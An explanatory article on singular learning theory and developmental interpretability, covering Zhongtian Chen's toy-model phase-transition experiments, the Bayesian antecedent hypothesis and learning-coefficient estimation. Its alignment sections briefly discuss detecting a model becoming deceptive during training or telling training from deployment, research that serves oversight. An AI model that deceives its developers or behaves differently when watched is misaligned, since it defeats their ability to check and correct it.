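# Zhongtian Chen's work and the alignment case for developmental interpretability

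## What developmental interpretability claims and how it might help alignment

Developmental interpretability studies how the internal structure of neural networks forms during training, whereas most interpretability research examines the finished network. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed the approach as a contribution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. The hope is that developers who can see a dangerous capability or a bad value forming can intervene before training ends. Three of the paper's four authors, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden, formed the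 core team of Timaeus, a research organisation launched in October 2023. The fourth, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, set its research agenda from the University of Melbourne and later joined it.

Zhongtian Chen, whom Timaeus described in February 2024 as a PhD student at Melbourne, wrote two papers with Murfet that bear on whether this could work. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough to compare its sudden changes with exact predictions. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) proves a theorem about what the field's main measurement detects in language models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) credits the first paper with one of the ideas that let researchers apply SLT to networks trained in the ordinary way.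 Both of Chen's papers are technical, and each mentions AI safety in about one clause. Chen does not appear to have published a separate statement on alignment, so the alignment argument set out here belongs to Hoogland, Murfet and their colleagues, not to Chen.

### Loss, posterior and learning coefficient

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a network that predicts $y$ from $x$, the loss of a parameter setting $w$ is the average of $-\log p(y|x,w)$, which is large when the network gives the actual $y$ a low probability.

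The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), follows the loss downhill step by step and ends with one parameter setting. Bayesian learning instead gives every setting a weight, and this distribution of weights is the posterior. After $n$ examples, the weight of a setting $w$ is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the loss on those examples and $\varphi$ is the prior, the weight $w$ had before any data. Because $n$ multiplies the loss, more data reduces the relative weight of settings that fit badly. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, but SLT uses it as an idealised learner that one can prove theorems about.

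In classical statistical models, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and even a tiny change to a setting changes the predictions. Statisticians call these models regular. As data accumulate, a regular model's posterior narrows into a bell curve around the best setting. Neural networks break both conditions. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a dead neuron, one whose input never reaches the threshold at which it fires. Its output is always zero, so the weights that carry this output onward can take any value without changing what the network does. This freedom is interesting because different solutions to the same problem have different amounts and kinds of it, as Murfet explained in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

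The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) measures this freedom. Chen and Murfet define it using the volume of settings near $w^*$, a setting at the bottom of a dip in the loss, whose loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

With a single parameter and the loss $w^2$, the settings within tolerance form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so λ is 1/2. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss rises this way in every direction, which gives $\lambda = d/2$. Singular models can have a lower λ. In an example Murfet gave Filan, the model has ten parameters but the loss near its minimum is a sum of only eight squares, because two parameters make no difference. Then λ is 4, where a regular model would have 5, and tightening the tolerance a hundredfold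 shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^8$ instead of $10^{10}$. Counting the directions that don't affect the loss is not always enough to find λ. The loss $w^4$ has no such direction, but it is flatter than $w^2$ near its minimum, and its λ is 1/4. A low λ marks a simple solution, one that many neighbouring settings implement almost equally well, and a high λ marks one that needs its parameters set precisely. For real networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter settings near the trained one and measuring how far the loss rises on average.

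Now suppose the landscape has several dips, each with its own loss and its own λ. To find out which one the posterior favours, add up the posterior weight (before normalising) over the region around each dip and take minus the logarithm. The result is the region's free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its approximate value for large $n$:

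$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The first term is the lowest loss in the region multiplied by the number of examples, $n$. The second is a penalty for complexity, which grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The theory of transitions follows from this difference in growth rate. In an invented example, one region is simple and another has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 2. At 500 examples, the better fit lowers the second region's free energy by 5 units and the extra complexity raises it by about 12, so the posterior concentrates in the simple region. At 5,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 50 and the complexity raises it by 17. The two effects balance at about 1,460 examples, and around that point most of the posterior moves from one region to the other without passing gradually through the settings in between. Chen and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition, and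 the mechanism behind it internal model selection.

The formula holds in the limit of unlimited data, and the terms it omits could matter with realistic amounts of data. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that for networks with very many parameters, the error at finite data may be huge, possibly exponential in something like the number of parameters. Murfet conceded to Filan the milder point that theory alone could not guarantee that the predicted jumps would appear, even in toy systems.

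A second gap lies between the posterior and SGD. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that argues for using SLT in alignment, concedes that most results in the theory concern Bayesian inference and that SGD need not reach the parameters where the posterior concentrates. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a training run is a single point moving through parameter space, and that physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes people report in training are phase transitions in the SLT sense, because the same loss landscape shapes both SGD and the posterior. Chen and colleagues made this conjecture precise as the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis and examined it in their toy model.

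### The 2023 agenda

Developmental interpretability starts from the observation that proposals for aligning advanced AI tend to assume someone will be able to look inside a network and tell, for example, whether it works out an honest answer and then disguises it, or whether it can distinguish training from deployment. Checking inputs against outputs cannot settle such questions, as people who verify ordinary software know. Reading the parameters does not settle them either, as Watanabe points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024). In a singular model, a parameter has no uniquely determined role, so inspecting it does not reveal whether the model has learned what its designer intended. Watanabe also counts phase transitions in learning among the problems for alignment.

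Hoogland and colleagues propose to come at the finished network through its history, much as embryologists explain an organism by the steps that built it. Their argument has four links:

1. Enough of a network's important structure forms in phase transitions during training for these to organise the study of the whole.
2. Quantities from SLT, the learning coefficient above all, change at a transition, so researchers can detect it and, with finer tools, trace it to a subset of the weights.
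3. A detected transition tells evaluators and other interpretability tools when and where to look, which makes safety work cheaper.
4. In what the post calls the ideal scenario, developers step in to prevent misaligned values or capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or they stop the training run.

The third link saves effort only if there are far fewer transitions than things to explain. Hoogland illustrates this with a zebrafish embryo, whose cells pass through a series of branchings on the way to their final types, and says there are logarithmically fewer transitions than end states. This is true if transitions combine freely, since ten yes-or-no changes can produce 1,024 outcomes, but not for a simple branching tree, where the number of two-way splits is just one less than the number of final types. Which of the two a large network resembles is an empirical question, and much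 of the agenda's practical appeal depends on the answer.

The fourth link requires much more than the second. The LLC is a single number, and a jump in it is evidence that something has changed, but does not show what. The free energy formula does not distinguish a transition that makes the network deceptive from one that teaches it long division, so someone still has to examine the network's internals to identify the new structure. This is why Hoogland and colleagues present detection as a guide for other tools.

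Mikhail Samin, a commenter on the post, asked whether researchers could predict a transition before it happened. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind a transition. The learning coefficient had seemed to move earlier in the toy model, but he did not know whether it moved early enough to catch structure as it starts to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand the new structure is present at the transition itself. If so, a developer might not need forecasts and could instead save copies of the network during training and examine those from just before and after each transition.

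The authors also listed four ways the programme could fail, which they called "Axes of Failure". Transitions might be too infrequent, with a few large structures forming this way while nearly everything else accumulates gradually and leaves no marker. They might be too frequent, happening almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to pick out the important ones. They might be too large, each involving most of the model, so that researchers would have to interpret the entire network again after every transition. Or they might be too isolated, so that researchers understand many separate structures but cannot combine them into an account of the final model.

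These failures would not be equally serious. If transitions are too isolated, researchers could not use them to understand the whole network, but could still detect when particular structures form. If transitions are too infrequent, even that detection is unreliable, because a dangerous capability could develop gradually without one. The post offers evidence only against transitions being too large. It cites findings that networks can reach excellent performance when training can change their weights in only a few directions, and that much of a trained network can be pruned away. Both findings suggest that learning is fairly local.

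In its launch announcement that October, Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew was that nobody could yet say how common transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. In the discussion below the announcement, one of Chen's co-authors on the 2023 paper described another way the agenda could fail. Transitions probably range in size from the onset of in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt), which changes how the whole network computes, down to the storage of a single feature. The large ones are easy to see and may not require SLT. If there is a wide gap between the large transitions and the small ones, and everything that matters for alignment happens in the small ones, studying it could take a great deal of computation or much more sophisticated ideas.

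### Whether transitions deserve the central place

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed the post by Hoogland and colleagues more than a year after it appeared, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that it should centre on phase transitions. For Kosoy, the great promise of SLT is that it may explain generalisation, meaning how a trained network behaves on inputs it has not seen, whether or not phase transitions turn out to matter. Alignment methods have to generalise correctly from limited data, and researchers need to know when they will. A sufficiently universal theory might even help to infer human values from human behaviour, since a learning process produced that behaviour too. Kosoy also noted that the theory still needs to explain how SGD relates to ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, and what distinguishes actual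 architectures such as transformers from singular models in general.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had earlier criticised the same post from the opposite side, saying it undersold its own case. In what he called a hand-wavy version of that case, he argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so anyone watching has plenty of warning and can extrapolate where its behaviour is heading, which makes safety problems much easier. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so he concluded that transitions are what a safety team most needs to detect.

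Kosoy and Wentworth can both be right, because Kosoy is asking what the theory should explain and Wentworth is asking where an overseer is most likely to be taken by surprise. But Wentworth's argument requires transitions to seem quick to an overseer, and later evidence counts against this. Timaeus reported in February 2024 that the transitions it had found in small transformers were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps, and for that reason its researchers began to call them "developmental stages" instead. A slow stage gives an attentive overseer time to notice it, but there may be no visible sign to notice, since some of these stages barely show in the loss. There is still a case for SLT measurements, but unlike Wentworth's, it depends almost entirely on changes being hidden rather than sudden.

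Murfet's account of how the research could help alignment has moved closer to Kosoy's. He told Filan that the core problem is that developers align models by shaping their training data, and some patterns in data may get written into a network more deeply than others. The good behaviour that developers add through fine-tuning may be shallower than arithmetic, planning and reasoning, which explain a vast range of examples, and it may give way when the model meets unfamiliar conditions. He would like to use SLT to measure which structures are deep and which are fragile. He described this as a motivating story without much support so far, and said it was still unclear whether phases and phase transitions are relevant to very large models.

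### From reading networks to steering them

In its review of 2024, Timaeus described a wider programme, based on the idea that training data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of learning, and learning selects the algorithms the network ends up with. Researchers would study the geometry of the landscape to infer these algorithms, and choose training data to shape them for alignment. Hoogland calls this use of data "patterning" and compares it to materials science, where researchers can sometimes start from the properties they want and work out how to make a material that has them. He argues that existing alignment techniques are ordinary deep learning techniques with different data, so a theory of what data do to a network would be a theory of alignment in practice. This programme relies less than the 2023 plan on detecting bad transitions and more on choosing data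 that lead to good ones.

Many researchers had also begun to use "developmental interpretability" for any study that applies interpretability tools at several points in training. In 2025 Hoogland asked that people call this broader practice, which is older than Timaeus and does not need SLT, "interpretability-over-time". He reserved the original name for a specific method, in which researchers model SGD as an idealised Bayesian learner, use SLT to derive predictions and measuring instruments for that learner, and then try both on networks trained by SGD. He also gave a practical reason for having begun with development. The only instrument in the early work was the LLC, which gives a single number at any one point but far more information when tracked over training. With finer instruments, researchers can now learn something about a finished network without its history.

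In 2026, people from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, founded Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. The founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Resolution aims to have a staff of 40 to 80 within two years. It has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on the need for computing power. By comparison, Timaeus started in 2023 with about $145,000.

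SLT is one of several approaches that Resolution, the new organisation, is betting on, and it says all of them could fail. Resolution writes in its launch statement that SLT "might give us the knobs" of training, meaning knowledge of when an intervention would most influence a model's behaviour. Even if SLT succeeded, it would not determine what that behaviour ought to be. For that, Resolution looks to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves, such as having two models debate an answer in front of a judge.

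## Experiments on a toy model with 18 parameters

Chen and colleagues looked for phase transitions in a network small enough that they could work out much of its loss landscape on paper. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They also noticed that it learned in surprisingly discrete steps.

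The network takes in six numbers, compresses them to two and tries to reconstruct the original six. In Chen's version only one of the six is active at a time. The data source picks a feature at random, gives it a size between 0 and 1, and leaves the other five at zero. The network then computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with two rows and six columns, $b$ is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That makes 12 + 6 = 18 parameters.

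Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature $j$ is active with size $x$, output $i$ is $W_i \cdot W_j\,x + b_i$, or zero if that number is negative. Ideally only output $j$ would respond. But a plane can contain at most four arrows that are all at least 90 degrees apart, so with six arrows some outputs respond to the wrong features. A negative bias suppresses this interference, but it also suppresses weak signals from the right feature.

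### Why the solutions are polygons

The loss here is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over all possible inputs. Chen and his co-authors derived a closed formula for it, which adds up contributions from single arrows and from pairs of arrows and divides the total by 18. If two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, and the bias is negative but too weak to cancel the interference completely, output $i$ picks up a contribution from feature $j$ of

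$$\frac{(W_i\cdot W_j+b_i)^3}{W_i\cdot W_j}$$

Arrows 90 degrees or more apart contribute nothing when the bias is zero or negative. A feature that the network ignores contributes exactly 1, which adds 1/18 (about 0.056) to the loss.

The researchers next looked for critical points, the settings at which the loss has no slope in any direction. Training slows down near such points, so plateaus may occur there. If the arrows are evenly spaced and all have the same length and bias, symmetry reduces the problem to two polynomial equations in the length and the bias, which the researchers solved by computer. With six arrows, the only admissible solution has length 1.32 and bias −0.62. The tips of the arrows form a regular hexagon, which the paper calls a 6-gon. With five arrows, the length is 1.17 and the bias is −0.28.

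The researchers also proved that the 5-gon remains a critical point in the six-feature network if the sixth arrow has zero length and its bias is negative. This network reconstructs five features fairly well and leaves out the sixth. Its loss is 0.06874, about four-fifths of which comes from the missing feature. The 6-gon reconstructs all six features but with more interference, and its loss is 0.04819. There are also 4-gons, which reconstruct four features perfectly and leave out two, and many variants of these shapes. The paper lists 18 families in all.

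For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, because only their lengths and the angles between them matter. The loss therefore rises from a 6-gon in 17 of the 18 directions, and λ is 8.5. At a 5-gon, the spare arrow's two coordinates can also change a little, and its bias can vary, without affecting the sixth output. This removes three more directions, leaving 14, so λ is 7.

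### From five corners to six

These are the quantities that the free energy formula needs. For the 6-gon minus the 5-gon, the calculation in the paper comes to

$$F_6 - F_5 \approx -0.02055\,n + 1.5\log n + 2.75$$

The posterior puts more weight on the 5-gon while this difference is positive and on the 6-gon once it is negative. The difference is about +7.6 at 100 examples, crosses zero at 601, and is about −7.4 at 1,000, which favours the 6-gon by more than a thousand to one.

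The first two terms alone would put the crossing at about 445. The constant 2.75, which reflects the prior, delays it to 601. Chen's team used a bell curve centred on zero as the prior, so large parameters start with less weight. This disfavours the 6-gon, which has longer arrows and stronger biases than the 5-gon. They say the constant terms in the free energy are not well understood, and they assume the main one comes from the prior. The direction of the move is therefore a much firmer prediction than the figure of 601.

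To test it, they drew samples from the posterior with a standard algorithm, using ten fresh datasets for each value of $n$. They ran six chains per dataset and sorted the samples by the number of corners and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. The sorting was imperfect, so they also inspected clusters of samples by eye, which confirmed the switch. Below about 400 examples, many samples resembled no known critical point, and they warn against reading much into the match there.

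They repeated the experiment with fewer features. With four, the 4-gon has zero loss and, as predicted, held most of the posterior at every $n$. With five, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. A variant of the 4-gon with lower loss but higher λ never dominated, also as predicted. This is good evidence for the theory, since selection by loss alone would have favored the variant.

The paper's definition of the likelihood multiplies the squared error by one half, but the losses in the six-feature calculation above omit that factor. Including it would move the predicted crossing to about 1,317 examples, far from where it occurs in the samples. The simplest explanation is that the sampling code also omitted the factor, in which case theory and experiment agree, but the paper does not address the discrepancy.

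### Runs with SGD

To study ordinary training, Chen and colleagues also ran SGD on datasets of 1,000 examples, in two sets of experiments. In one, they started each run at a 4-gon with a little noise added and trained for 4,500 passes through the data. In the other, they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at $n = 100$ and trained for 5,000 passes.

In both, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus that matched the losses of the known critical points. The estimated λ jumped up each time the loss dropped. The authors call the pair of curves "opposing staircases". A typical run went from one variant of the 4-gon to another and then to the 5-gon.

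The starting points limit how general this result is. The authors chose the noisy 4-gons because runs from there would pass through high-loss critical points, making transitions easier to see. Even so, an appendix reports transitions in only seven runs from 30 random seeds. The other 400 runs began where the posterior was already concentrated. Neither set shows what the network does from an ordinary random start.

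The λ estimates along these runs are also rough. A true λ cannot be negative, but the estimates for some of the simplest solutions were, because the sampler had moved away from the solution into a region of lower loss. The authors could not know in advance which critical points a run would visit, so they used the same sampler settings throughout and relied only on the order of the estimates. They got the values below by tuning the sampler for each solution and discarding the chains that had escaped. The 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon whose sixth bias is fixed at 1/12, so that the network always outputs the ignored feature's average value.

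| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 0.1111 | not derived | 5.3 |
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

All three estimates that can be compared with an exact value are too high, by 0.5 to 1.4. The estimator also gives the 5⁺-gon a higher value than the 6-gon, although their true values are equal. This gap is within the scatter between chains, so it is not a serious failure, but it means that small differences in estimated λ are not very reliable even in a network with 18 parameters.

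### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

It is not very surprising that SGD and the posterior favour the same polygons, since both depend on the same loss landscape. Whether they move between the polygons in related ways is a harder question. The paper's Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training takes a network from one critical point to another, there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions. The converse need not hold, since the posterior may make jumps that SGD never makes, perhaps because the two regions are far apart or a high ridge of loss separates them.

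The move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon seems to be such a case. It is the clearest transition in the posterior, but Chen and coauthors never saw SGD make it. They suggest that it may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. This does not contradict the hypothesis, but it is a problem for using the posterior to forecast a training run.

The authors observed eight kinds of transition under SGD and used the free energy formula to look for an antecedent of each. For six of them, the free energy curves cross where they should. Several runs went from a 4-gon variant to the 5-gon, for instance, and the curves cross at about 380 examples, which is the estimated location of that transition's antecedent. The analysis was inconclusive for the other two, both between high-loss variants of the 4-gon, because any crossing would come at such a small $n$ that modest errors in λ or the constants could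 remove it.

I would not call six out of eight a strong test, because the hypothesis is rather easy to satisfy. A Bayesian transition counts as an antecedent if two regions swap places in the posterior's ranking, even if a third region holds nearly all the weight. And if we ignore the constants, the formula predicts a swap for essentially any move in this model that lowers the loss and raises λ. So most of the evidence for antecedents is the same staircase pattern combined with a formula.

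 Sampling confirmed just one transition in the six-feature network, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, and that is the one SGD did not make.

SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon while training on only 1,000 examples. By the paper's figures, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon in posterior probability at about 1,600 examples, long after the 6-gon has come to dominate the posterior. At 1,000 examples, the 6-gon has the highest posterior probability, followed by the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon, so SGD moved to a region with lower posterior probability than the one it left. The connection between transitions in the posterior and transitions in SGD training can therefore be loose, and the number of examples in the theory is not a stand-in for training time.

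An older explanation for the staircases does not need Bayesian statistics. Researchers had already described how gradient descent in deep linear networks, which lack a nonlinear step like ReLU, moves past a series of saddle points from simple solutions to more complex ones. Chen's team discusses this work and regards SLT as a possible theoretical basis for it. Their SGD experiments fit both explanations.

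### SGD and the posterior since 2023

Kosoy, who complained that SLT lacks an account of SGD, suggested that someone might extend the theory to a learner that is practical to run, such as a sampling algorithm that approaches the posterior only in the long run. The extended theory would include a geometric quantity that governs how long the algorithm takes, much as λ governs how much data a learner needs. The toy model shows why this time matters. At 4,000 examples, most of the sampler's chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, although the 6-gon had lower loss and the same λ. If an algorithm designed to explore the posterior fails to reach the 6-gon, SGD may well fail too.

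Murfet told Filan in 2024 that the step from the posterior to SGD had no rigorous justification and that he did not expect one soon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the two as closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue have derived SGD and many other training procedures as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. Their derivation gives a reason to expect some resemblance, but not a way to predict which regions a particular run will visit.

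*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) addresses the gap more directly. It models late training as SGD diffusing through the low-loss region like a fluid through porous rock, with λ describing the shape of the pores. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD settles into a version of the posterior adjusted for how easily it can reach each part of that region. They tested this by training many identical small networks on a simple classification task and comparing where the runs ended with approximate posterior samples. The raw distributions differed, with SGD favouring one cluster of solutions more than the posterior did. After the adjustment, they nearly coincided. However, the adjustment has a free scale, which was chosen to best fit the SGD results. The theory also assumes that training has roughly settled and that λ is locally constant, so it doesn't cover the transitions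 themselves. The result helps relate SGD's endpoints to the posterior, but it isn't evidence for or against the antecedent hypothesis.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how noise moves the parameters among equally good solutions after the loss has reached its minimum. For example, the loss $x^4y^2$ is zero along both axes, with λ equal to 1/2 on the $x$-axis and 1/4 on the $y$-axis. A heuristic calculation suggests that a noisy learner starting on the $x$-axis drifts to the origin, crosses to the $y$-axis and stays there. Larsson's general result also indicates a drift towards solutions with lower λ, with a pull that becomes extremely strong close to them.

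This agrees with the posterior, which also gives more weight to the simpler of two equally good solutions. But λ falls here, whereas it rises in the staircases. A move that lowers λ at equal loss would normally have no Bayesian antecedent, because the posterior gives more weight to the simpler region from the start and never switches. SGD could therefore behave in a fully Bayesian way and still violate the hypothesis. Larsson has not proved that the learner converges to the limiting process he describes, and he assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which may not be true of SGD. His method also requires a smoother loss than ReLU networks provide, and the toy model's loss is not smooth enough at the 4-gons.

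Experiments since 2023 have given mixed evidence. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent searches a grid for cheese, which is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. It first learns to drift up and left, then to head firmly for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret (the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy) falls sharply while the estimated λ rises. This extends the staircase pattern to reinforcement learning, but the paper still describes the link between the Bayesian theory and SGD as a conjecture. Four of its five authors, including Murfet, work at Timaeus.

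*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a network similar to Chen's, also with six inputs and two hidden dimensions. Between the start of training and step 250, the loss dropped and the estimated λ fell to less than a third of its initial value. Unlike in Chen's experiments, the researchers used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes, and gave some features more importance than others. Their "before" measurement also comes from an untrained network, which need not be near any critical point, so this is not a clean counterexample to the hypothesis. Still, the result suggests that λ does not always rise when the loss drops suddenly, and that the choice of starting point in the 2023 experiments may have mattered.

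Much of the field has stopped relying on the hypothesis. According to *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, researchers now take a checkpoint from an ordinary training run and treat its neighbourhood as a small Bayesian model. They use this local posterior to study the parameters SGD has reached, without assuming that the full posterior would concentrate there. This more modest use of SLT avoids most of the difficulties above, but it gives up on predicting transitions from the free energy.

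### From 18 parameters to millions

Unlike any language model, the toy model has several solutions whose loss and λ are known exactly, so researchers can measure how far off a sampler or an estimator is. But nobody has derived λ for the 4-gons in the six-feature network. Larger networks keep the small polygons. The 5-gon, for example, remains a critical point however many features are added. But a polygon that uses every feature, as the 6-gon does here, may not exist in a larger network. Chen's team checked every number of features from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four and found none of the required kind. They conjecture that one always exists when the number is a multiple of four.

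The toy model's phases are also unusually easy to tell apart. The whole network is in one phase at a time, and counting corners is usually enough to identify it. Murfet told Filan that he would not expect this of a very large model, which learns many things at once. One part might be stuck on a plateau while another is memorising the names of US presidents, and the total loss would keep falling smoothly. If such a model has phases, he said, they probably belong to particular subsets of the weights and perhaps to particular kinds of data. Experiments on a network with 18 parameters and a single task cannot show whether such phases exist, or whether anyone could identify them.

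## A theorem about what learning coefficient estimates measure

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a language model, so researchers who track it through training rely on estimates. Chen and Murfet (2025) studied which patterns in the training text can affect those estimates and which are too weak to do so.

### The estimator

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the estimator that most of the field uses, based on parameter settings sampled near the trained ones, $w^*$:

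$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) \text{ over the samples} - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. The sampler weights each setting by $e^{-n\beta r}$, where $r$ is how far its loss is above the minimum. The volume of settings with loss within $r$ of the minimum grows as $r^\lambda$. The average rise in loss is therefore $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying it by $n\beta$ recovers λ. If λ is 4 and $n\beta$ is 100, the loss rises by 0.04 on average.

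The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which moves the parameters in small noisy steps:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\right] + \text{noise}$$

$L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch of data. The first term in the brackets pulls the parameters towards lower loss. The second pulls them back towards $w^*$, more strongly when the localisation strength γ is larger. The step size η also sets the variance of the noise. Watanabe's theory suggests $\beta = 1/\log n$, but experimenters often choose other values because the sampler behaves better with them.

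All of these settings can spoil an estimate. Lau and colleagues warn that if the steps are too small, the sampler may not explore far enough and the estimate comes out too low. If the steps are too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate comes out too high or diverges. A weak γ can let the sampler escape to a region of lower loss, which is how some estimates in the toy model came out negative, while a strong γ can overwhelm the loss's effect on the sampler. There is also no proof that the estimator converges to λ with this kind of localisation. Lau and colleagues conjecture that it does under certain conditions on γ, which they leave for later work.

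### Checks against known values

The main evidence that the estimator works comes from deep linear networks. Such a network is a product of matrices, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its loss landscape is still complicated, but the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for its learning coefficient. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared estimates with this formula for random networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. They also tried a small ReLU network, for which nobody knows the true λ, and found that the SGLD estimates agreed almost exactly with those from a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. They left open whether the estimates are accurate for nonlinear networks in general.

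Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among perfect solutions, but Furman and Lau estimated λ at randomly chosen ones, where the true value could have been higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose λ they could calculate exactly. They then tested five samplers, and plain SGLD did rather badly. In their main example, it was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. It also underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but not at typical ones, which would exaggerate the difference between simple and complex solutions.

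RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of settings and ranked solutions more accurately, although it overestimated λ at typical solutions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found it superior to plain SGLD, and used the known λ values for deep linear networks to choose sampler settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland had no true values to compare with for a small transformer, but RMSProp-SGLD gave more consistent results. When the step size was too large, it failed visibly, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

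Theory does not explain why either sampler works as well as it does. The usual convergence proofs assume that the slope of the loss grows at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this is false for any deep linear network with more than one layer. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that he had at first been extremely pessimistic about estimating λ at scale. He tentatively explained the success by saying that λ depends on relatively robust features of the posterior, which a crude sampler can pick up. He said researchers had basically no idea whether the estimates for language models were accurate. He thought the absolute values were most likely wrong but had more confidence in how the estimates changed.

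### The local-minimum puzzle

Language models raise a further problem. The theory defines λ at a local minimum, the bottom of a dip in the loss. Elliott and colleagues, who use the estimator in reinforcement learning, likewise say that interpreting its output as an approximation to the true λ makes sense near such a point. A language model in the middle of training is very unlikely to be at one. Its loss is still falling, so the sampler should be able to move to lower loss and return a negative estimate. In practice, researchers get stable, positive estimates that change along with the model's behaviour.

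In a 2024 study of small transformers, Hoogland, Murfet and others speculated that the procedure was measuring λ for a different loss function, one for which the current parameters are at a critical point. Chen and Murfet's candidate for this function is the loss on only those patterns in the text that the model has already learned. To make this precise, they needed to define a pattern.

### From text to modes

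Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of each sequence of tokens following another can be written in a table, with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible continuation. This table is a matrix, so it defines a linear map from contexts to continuations. Chen and Murfet define lengths in the space of contexts so that common contexts count for more, which is equivalent to multiplying each column by the square root of its context's probability. They then apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern, which they call a mode, consists of a set of weights on contexts, a set of weights on continuations, and a strength called the singular value.

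The simplest mode is an absolute bigram, a context and a continuation that occur only together. Suppose "Burkina" and "Faso" were single tokens and neither ever appeared without the other. The column for "Burkina" would contain a single 1, in the row for "Faso", and the rest of that row would be zeros. The pair would form a mode by itself, with a singular value equal to the square root of the pair's probability. That value is 0.01 for a pair that makes up one in 10,000 two-token sequences, and 0.001 for a pair that makes up one in a million.

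Real text has looser patterns. Chen and Murfet computed modes for samples from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. One of the strongest modes for two-token contexts connects "in response", "in order" and "were subjected", among many others, with the next token "to". Another connects text inside an open bracket with the closing bracket. These examples show that modes can be recognisable patterns, but not which modes are weak enough to ignore. In this experiment, Chen and Murfet did not weight contexts by frequency, and they excluded the rarest patterns by discarding two-token contexts that appeared fewer than ten times.

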